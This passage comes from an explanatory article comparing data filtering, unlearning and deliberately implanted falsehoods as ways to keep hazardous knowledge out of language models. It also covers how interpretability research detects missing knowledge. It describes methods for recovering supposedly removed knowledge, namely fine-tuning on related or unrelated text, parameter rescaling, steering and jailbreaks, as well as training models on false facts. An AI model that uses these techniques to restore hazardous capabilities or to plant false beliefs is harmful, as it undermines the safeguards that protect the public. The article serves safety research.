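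Wang and colleagues urge caution about using their method outside research. They recommend that any developer who uses it in a widely deployed model tell the model that it has been trained this way, though not necessarily which facts are false, and announce the decision publicly. They note that current models often express discomfort at the idea of being taught false information. It is an open question whether models have preferences that matter morally. Wang and colleagues also worry that models could come to expect such treatment and stop trusting what people tell them, even when it is true.

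Announcing that a model had been trained on false information would warn malicious users too. The warning might still deter them, because they wouldn't know which answers were wrong, but it would give legitimate researchers the same reason to avoid the model. A developer who filters the training data instead can say openly which subjects are missing without weakening the safeguard.

### Falsehoods that spread too far or not far enough

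To spoil a whole procedure, a false belief has to change the model's answers about related steps without changing its answers about medicine or laboratory safety. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* suggests that this balance is hard to achieve. In a three-billion-parameter model, training on false facts consistently changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. Control beliefs were more stable in an eight-billion-parameter model, but the related beliefs didn't always change much.

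Teaching a model false information can have side effects well beyond the subject. Sutradhar and Roger's models, for example, became more likely to accept invented things as real. Larger models may confine false beliefs to the subject better, but that also makes the beliefs easier to get around by asking about the procedure indirectly.

Filtering also damages a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but it leaves gaps that a developer can find with ordinary tests and fill with additional harmless text. A false belief that has spread is harder to find, because the developer would have to think of the question that reveals it.

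### Checking the answer elsewhere

A user can check a model's answer against a paper, a website or another model. Two developers probably wouldn't implant the same falsehood unless they had agreed on it, so a user could look for falsehoods where their models disagree. Automated checks may also work. Alber and colleagues compared medical answers with a database of known relationships between medical concepts and caught more than 90% of the harmful content.

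The misinformed model may even help to find its own errors. When Wang and colleagues gave models both the true and the false account and asked which was more likely, the models became better at recognising the truth. The researchers also expect that a model working as an agent might gradually correct its false beliefs as it encounters contradictory information. A filtered model with a search tool could find the same information, so neither safeguard does much to stop a model from learning the truth this way.

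Some users would look for the falsehoods directly. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model about its surprising beliefs often revealed the ones they had implanted. The method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* would be harder to use, because it compares a model before and after fine-tuning. A developer could keep the earlier version private, or add the falsehoods during pretraining so that no earlier version existed.

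Misinformation might work best against novices who rely on one model and don't check its answers. A planted error could waste a novice's time, as the models' accidental errors may have done in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. If the model were ignorant instead, and its answer made that clear, the novice would go straight to another source. The falsified documents provided a slight delay at best against a skilled attacker who can fine-tune an open-weight model on accurate papers.

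### When false instructions are dangerous

A procedure that fails to produce a weapon can still injure someone. Even the orange-juice recipe ends with the user lighting a piece of cloth. If a model has learned that a soup contains breadcrumbs instead of almonds, its answer to someone with a nut allergy may be that the soup is safe to eat. A wrong ingredient in a chemical procedure could harm the person who tries it and uninvolved neighbours. A model that lacks the correct information can also produce dangerous false advice, but a developer who implants a falsehood has chosen it and bears more responsibility for the result.

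Experts could check that each falsehood leads to a harmless failure, but few people know the real procedures well enough to predict what happens when someone gets them wrong. The false documents would also create a new hazard, because anyone who compared them with the originals could see which steps the experts thought worth changing. A leaked list of filter keywords would reveal less, because it would name the sensitive subjects but not the most important details of a procedure.

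## What does missing knowledge look like inside a model?

A model that gives a false recipe may still hold the true one in its parameters, and so may a model that has gone through unlearning. Their answers can't show whether the knowledge remains, so some researchers examine what happens inside the model between the question and the answer. They know a fair amount about how models recall facts, but much less about what happens when recall fails. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little research on the mechanisms behind deep and shallow ignorance. They released their filtered and unfiltered models partly so that others could study those mechanisms.

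### How a model stores and recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which update an activation for each token layer by layer. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward networks act as memories. If *x* is the activation at one token, the network's output is roughly

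output = Σ *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

Each key *k*ᵢ is a pattern that the activation may match, and each value *v*ᵢ is the information that the network adds when it matches. The function *f* is near zero for a poor match. Parameter editing uses the same idea to attach a new value to an old key.

Suppose the village with the almond soup is called Velmora, and the prompt is "In Velmora, cooks thicken the soup with". On the account that Geva and colleagues gave in a later study, recall takes roughly three steps:

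1. In the early and middle layers, the feed-forward networks add what the model associates with Velmora to the activation at the end of the name. This might include its region, its festivals and its almonds.
2. Attention heads carry the rest of the question, that it is about thickening soup, to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads pick the matching detail out of the activation for "Velmora" and copy it to the last token, where the model predicts "almonds".

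Meng and colleagues found similar locations in 2022 with a different method. They scrambled a model's input for the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the middle-layer activations at the subject's last token was often enough to bring the answer back.

This account is simplified, since a model may store a fact in several layers at once. It also fits knowledge about a named person or place better than knowledge of how to carry out a procedure.

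### Where recall can break down

In the simplest form of deep ignorance, no training document connects Velmora with almonds, so the feed-forward networks can add only general associations.

A model can also store a fact without being able to answer questions about it. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people. Models that had seen only one version of each biography could recite it but mostly failed to answer questions about it, even after being trained on questions about other people. Training on several versions with different wording and sentence order largely solved the problem. This seems to be because a model that has seen only one version attaches the fact to the words before it, not to the person's name. If a filter misses a single document and the model somehow memorises it, the hazardous fact might be stored this way, so that the document's opening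 words could elicit it but a question wouldn't.

Later training can weaken a fact until it hardly affects the output. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, illustrate this with a model whose only parameter, θ, starts at 0. One training example pushes θ towards either 1 or −1, and the secret is which of the two it was. All later examples push θ back towards 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the secret example moves θ to 0.1 or −0.1, and each later example multiplies it by 0.9. After 20 of them, θ is about 0.012 or −0.012. The model's answers are almost the same in either case, but anyone who checks the sign of θ learns the secret. In a real model, later training might overwrite a fact completely or leave a faint trace like this one, and nobody can tell which from the answers.

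Finally, something may block recall of a fact that the parameters still hold. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) presents a method that steers a model's activations away from an unwanted subject while the model runs. On Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to chance, and reduced MMLU accuracy by less than one point. The model scored like one never trained on the subject, but it had lost no knowledge because the method changed none of its parameters.

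### Do models represent whether they know something?

A model's activations may also contain a signal for whether it can recall facts about a subject. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for one with sparse autoencoders, the tool that Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens, and found directions that indicate whether a model recognises, for example, an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about people and things it knew, or invent details about ones it didn't.

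They had trained the autoencoders on the base model, before any chat training, but the directions still affected when the chat model refused. This suggests that chat training uses a signal that pretraining already produced. The directions also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry details from a name to the end of the prompt, which is the last step of recall in the account above.

Anthropic's 2025 study of the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku describes how such a signal could lead to a refusal. In that account, the model declines to answer by default, because features that represent being unable to answer are active when someone asks a question. If the name in the question is familiar, other features suppress them and the model answers. When the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact, this suppression can still happen, and the model makes something up.

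That failure could matter for filtered models. A filter might remove every technical paper on a virus but leave thousands of news reports that mention it, so the name would be familiar and the details missing. The model might then invent a procedure instead of declining. No published study appears to have looked for these signals in a model trained on filtered data. The closest evidence is from behaviour. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions unusually well, as one would expect if refusal training could build on a signal for unfamiliar subjects. O'Brien and colleagues never trained their models as chat assistants, but researchers could still look for the signal in them, since it exists in base models.

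Researchers would learn more from a causal test than from finding the signal. They could raise the familiarity signal while asking the model about Velmora's soup. A model that never learned the recipe should invent a thickener, whereas one that suppresses it might answer "almonds". A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because the model might be suppressing the recipe through another mechanism.

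### Clustered and scattered activations

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a way to detect knowledge without attacking the model or generating any text. They take a question about a subject and a paraphrase with the identifying names removed, such as "What do cooks in Velmora put in their soup?" and "What do cooks in the village put in their soup?" They then subtract one activation from the other:

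difference = activation for the question − activation for the anonymous version

Subtraction cancels most of what the two sentences share, such as grammar, and leaves what the name contributes. The differences for many questions should point in similar directions if the model has learned about the subject, and scatter if it hasn't.

One of their measures of scatter is an entropy. With the differences as the rows of a matrix **Z**,

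*S* = −log₂ tr(**K**²), where **K** = **ZZ**ᵀ / tr(**ZZ**ᵀ)

and tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. For four differences of equal length, *S* is 0 if all of them point the same way and 2 if they are all at right angles to one another.

The team compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about authors invented for a benchmark called TOFU, in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The differences were more scattered for the invented authors in every model. The measure that best separated the two sets runs from 0 to 1, and the average gap on it was 0.69. The contrast also held for Star Wars. But some of the scatter could come from the questions themselves, because the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the invented authors may have little in common.

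Peleg and colleagues also applied five unlearning methods to three models and then tried to recover the knowledge. Putting examples in the prompt recovered less of it when the activations were more scattered, with a rank correlation of −0.51. This association is useful but far too weak to certify a model. Other measures predicted the success of other attacks, and the direction of the relationship depended on the attack. One of the methods, RMU, pushes the activations for unwanted text in a random direction, so a change in their geometry could reflect the method rather than missing knowledge.

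They note that the ideal check would use a model trained from scratch on a corpus without the subject, but they consider this too expensive and infeasible. O'Brien and colleagues' models come close to it for biology. Researchers could ask the filtered and unfiltered versions the same questions about viruses and compare the scatter. The questions could not be the source of any difference. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published this comparison.

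### Why unlearning often leaves knowledge behind

In 2023, Jain and colleagues described fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that stay largely intact. Further fine-tuning on a related task could quickly revive a capability that seemed lost. Most unlearning is a form of fine-tuning, so it is likely to have the same weakness.

A common method, gradient difference, shows why. It trains the model to lower

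loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

where α sets how strongly the method protects other knowledge. The loss depends only on what the model outputs. To stop the model from saying "almonds", it is enough to keep the attention heads from copying that detail to the end of the prompt. Training then has little reason to change the feed-forward networks that store it.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports the same thing from reading a network's weights directly. Supposedly erased knowledge was still detectable there. It returned when the researchers fine-tuned the network, even on unrelated data, because the network tended to go back to its original way of encoding the knowledge. This would explain why ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking. The researchers have not yet established whether the result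 applies to the larger models that people use in practice.

Trying to unlearn something a model never knew causes a different problem. *Confess What You Know* (2026) examines requests to forget that mix memorised facts with facts the model has never seen. For a small unlearning step of size η, the harm to other knowledge is roughly

rise in retain loss ≈ η × (*g*_memorised · *g*_retain + *g*_unseen · *g*_retain)

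where each *g* is the gradient of the loss on one kind of text. The product for memorised facts was small, which suggests that the model stores them fairly separately from everything else. The product for unseen facts was much larger and accounted for most of the damage. A plausible reason is that there is no stored fact to change, so training degrades general abilities instead.

A developer who applies unlearning to a filtered model as a second safeguard might therefore do more harm than good. But this isn't inevitable, since O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models without a noticeable loss on general tests. The amount of damage to other abilities might also help to diagnose deep ignorance. If unlearning a subject harms a filtered model's other abilities much more than those of an otherwise identical unfiltered model, the filtered model probably has little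 specific knowledge of the subject to remove.

### Reteaching half of the facts

How fast a model relearns a subject is hard to interpret because the retraining supplies the facts being tested. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by teaching the model some of the facts and testing it on others.

Suppose a hundred villages each thicken their soup with a different, arbitrarily chosen ingredient, so knowing one village's recipe doesn't help with another's. A model correctly answers 90 of 100 four-choice questions about these ingredients before unlearning and 26 afterward. A researcher then fine-tunes it on the answers for 50 villages and tests it on the other 50.

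If the knowledge is gone, the model can only guess. It should get about 12 or 13 right, though chance could easily produce anything from 7 to 18. If it gets 41 right, most of the answers must already have been stored in the model, because nobody retaught them. Training on the first 50 villages only removed whatever kept the model from using its stored information about the rest.

A low score is less conclusive than a high one. A model that still knew 10% of the recipes and guessed the rest would average 32.5%, or about 16 correct answers out of 50, which is within the normal range for guessing. Distinguishing that model from an ignorant one with reasonable confidence would take nearly 300 questions. This is a serious limit for hazardous subjects, where the few remaining facts could be the important ones.

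Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with several sets of facts from pretraining, including the years of historical events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They retrained each unlearned model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. They then compared it with the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

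The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods when unlearning had removed little of the model's other knowledge. Because this ratio counts lucky guesses, it somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%, or about 79% of the original's margin over chance, which is still most of the knowledge. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On the historical dates, recovery stayed high even when unlearning was so strong that accuracy on the knowledge the model should have kept fell to 25%.

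One of the three methods trained the model on wrong answers, so the result is also relevant to misinforming models. It used every wrong option for each question, so the training didn't favor any single false answer. Training on a coherent false account might displace the truth more thoroughly, but nobody seems to have run this test on a model trained that way.

The results were different for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it random birth years for invented people and then made it unlearn them. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. Guessing alone would give about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the answers, so these methods may have removed most of the information. Many unlearning studies, including TOFU, use invented facts that the model has only just learned, so they may make unlearning look more thorough than it is for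 knowledge from pretraining.

The test also worked in a case designed to make it fail. Deeb and Roger taught a model birth dates by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then trained only the second half to hide some of the dates while still giving others. The first half was unchanged, so it still held the hidden dates. Accuracy on those dates fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

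### What else can move the score

A rise in the score doesn't always mean the model had hidden knowledge. If most of the 50 retaught villages use nuts, the model may learn to guess nuts for the other 50. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained on TOFU without the facts to be forgotten still answered a considerable share of the questions about them, and suggests that it inferred some answers from similar facts that remained.

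Retraining can also raise the score by teaching the format of the test, or cues such as the length of the answers.

The expected score for an ignorant model may not be 25% in the first place. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) examines 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions and judges 20 of them harmless, such as which command changes a file's permissions. If a model keeps its original 58% accuracy on those and guesses the rest, its score is

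(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%

Researchers use the texts that accompany WMDP as the forget set. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether those texts contain the answers to WMDP's questions. Only 46% of the correct cybersecurity answers shared even one long word with the texts. For biology, 93% did, but many of the matches were coincidental. A model could therefore lose everything in the forget set and still answer many of the questions.

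The best safeguard against all these errors is a control model that never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the random birthdays, and it reached 31.2% at most. Some of the excess over 25% is probably luck, because they reported the best result from many training settings. Such a control is usually unavailable for knowledge from pretraining, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could serve as one for biology. Researchers could apply unlearning to the unfiltered model, retrain it and a filtered model on half of a set of independent biology facts, and compare their scores on the other half.

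A low score can mislead too. Deeb and Roger warn that their test could fail if each hidden fact were stored in a different part of the network, since uncovering one would not uncover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practice on half of the exercises really does teach the model to do the other half.

### Does slow relearning show that knowledge is absent?

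The main evidence that filtered models are deeply ignorant of hazardous biology is that they learn it slowly. Rosati and colleagues argue that slow learning doesn't show deep ignorance, because learning speed depends on how a model's parameters are arranged as well as on the knowledge it contains.

Two models can have the same knowledge but learn at different speeds. This is true even of tiny models that multiply their input by two parameters, *a* and *b*, so that only the product *ab* affects the output. In one such model, both parameters are 1. In another, *a* is 10 and *b* is 0.1. The product is 1 in both, so the models always give the same output. But a small training step changes the product by an amount proportional to *a*² + *b*², which is 2 for the first model and about 100 for the second, so the second learns about 50 times as fast.

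Rosati and colleagues rescaled some parameters of O'Brien and colleagues' models without changing the models' answers, then fine-tuned the models on WMDP-Bio questions. The table shows percentage accuracy after 293 updates, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
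| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to fine-tuning once rescaling is taken into account. This conclusion is stronger than the results support. The rescaled filtered model caught up on the questions it had trained on, which it could partly memorise, but stayed six points behind on the others. The runs were also much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' longest ones, and used exam questions instead of scientific papers.

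The scores on held-out questions aren't much evidence of hidden knowledge either. Without rescaling, the filtered model scored about the same as always picking the longest answer does on the full WMDP-Bio. WMDP's questions also overlap, so training on some of them can teach the answers to others.

Still, slow relearning doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. The slowed version of the unfiltered model had trained on all the biology documents, yet it did slightly worse on held-out questions than the filtered model. Someone who saw only those two results might have wrongly concluded that the unfiltered model was the ignorant one. Comparisons of relearning speed are more convincing when researchers try several ways of fine-tuning each model and report the fastest.

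### Filtered, unlearned and misinformed models compared

| Evidence | Filtered | Unlearned | Misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Near chance without answer options, above chance with them | Often near chance; circuit breaking also stops the model from using a passage in the prompt | The implanted falsehood, if the training documents agree with one another |
| Relearning speed | Thousands of steps in the longest tests, but rescaling changes it | Usually a few hundred steps or fewer; unrelated text can be enough | Slightly slower than filtering alone on one test with falsified papers; untested for coherent falsehoods |
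| Accuracy on facts not retaught | Untested with independent facts | At least 88% of the original model's, for facts from pretraining (Deeb and Roger) | Equally high after training on assorted wrong answers; untested for coherent falsehoods |
| Probes and activation patterns | Untested | Probes can miss knowledge that jailbreaks recover; scatter partly predicts recovery (Peleg and colleagues) | Probes mostly classify the falsehood as true; *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* finds traces of the subject |
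| Causal interventions | Manipulating activations raised scores only when the options were visible; familiarity signals untested | Steering can bring back suppressed answers | Steering can bring up the implanted subject; untested for restoring the truth |

Probes are a weak test of whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model, because they read activations, and a method such as RMU disrupts activations while leaving much of the knowledge in the parameters. Deeb and Roger point out that probes on RMU models have low accuracy even though jailbreaks still work on them. A probe that found nothing in a filtered model would not, on its own, show deep ignorance.

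### What would count as proof of absence?

Deeb and Roger give an exact definition of removed information. Imagine that Velmora's cooks had used breadcrumbs instead of almonds, and that the developer had trained and treated the model in the same way. If the finished parameters would not be predictably different, they contain no information about the recipe. In symbols, *Y* is the true answer, θ is the trained model's parameters, and *U*(θ) is the parameters after unlearning. The condition is

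*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

Filtering can meet this condition by design. If nothing in the training data depends on whether the cooks use almonds or breadcrumbs, the parameters don't depend on it either, and there is no need to test the model. But a developer can't be sure of this with real web text, because the shop's accounts, the travel diary and the allergy leaflet would all have been different if the recipe had been different.

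Researchers could use invented facts to test whether filtering keeps information out of a model. They would make up 100 villages, toss a coin to decide whether each one uses almonds or breadcrumbs, and add documents about them to a corpus. After filtering the corpus and training a model on it, they would give the model's parameters to a team that didn't know the results of the coin tosses. The team could use any method to predict them, including probes, steering, or fine-tuning on some of the villages to predict the rest. If the team had to predict all 100 by guessing, it would get about 50 right on average, and 60 or more only about 3% of the time. A high score would therefore show that information had got through the filter. A score near 50 would show only that this team couldn't find any, and would be stronger evidence if several teams had tried different methods.

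Even proof that a model lacks some knowledge would not show that the knowledge is hard to restore. Rosati and colleagues construct a model whose internal representation contains no information about the answers, yet it learns them in a single training step. Conversely, a model could retain a trace of the knowledge too faint for anyone to use. Developers who care about misuse therefore need evidence of both what the parameters contain and how easily someone can add what is missing.

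For real hazardous knowledge, the most convincing evidence would come from comparing models. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier works which argue that a model probably lacks the mechanisms for a harmful behaviour if many different kinds of tampering fail to bring it out. An otherwise identical model trained without the hazardous documents can serve as a benchmark. If an unlearned model responded to probes, steering and the relearning test as that model did, its ignorance would be about as deep as filtering can make it.
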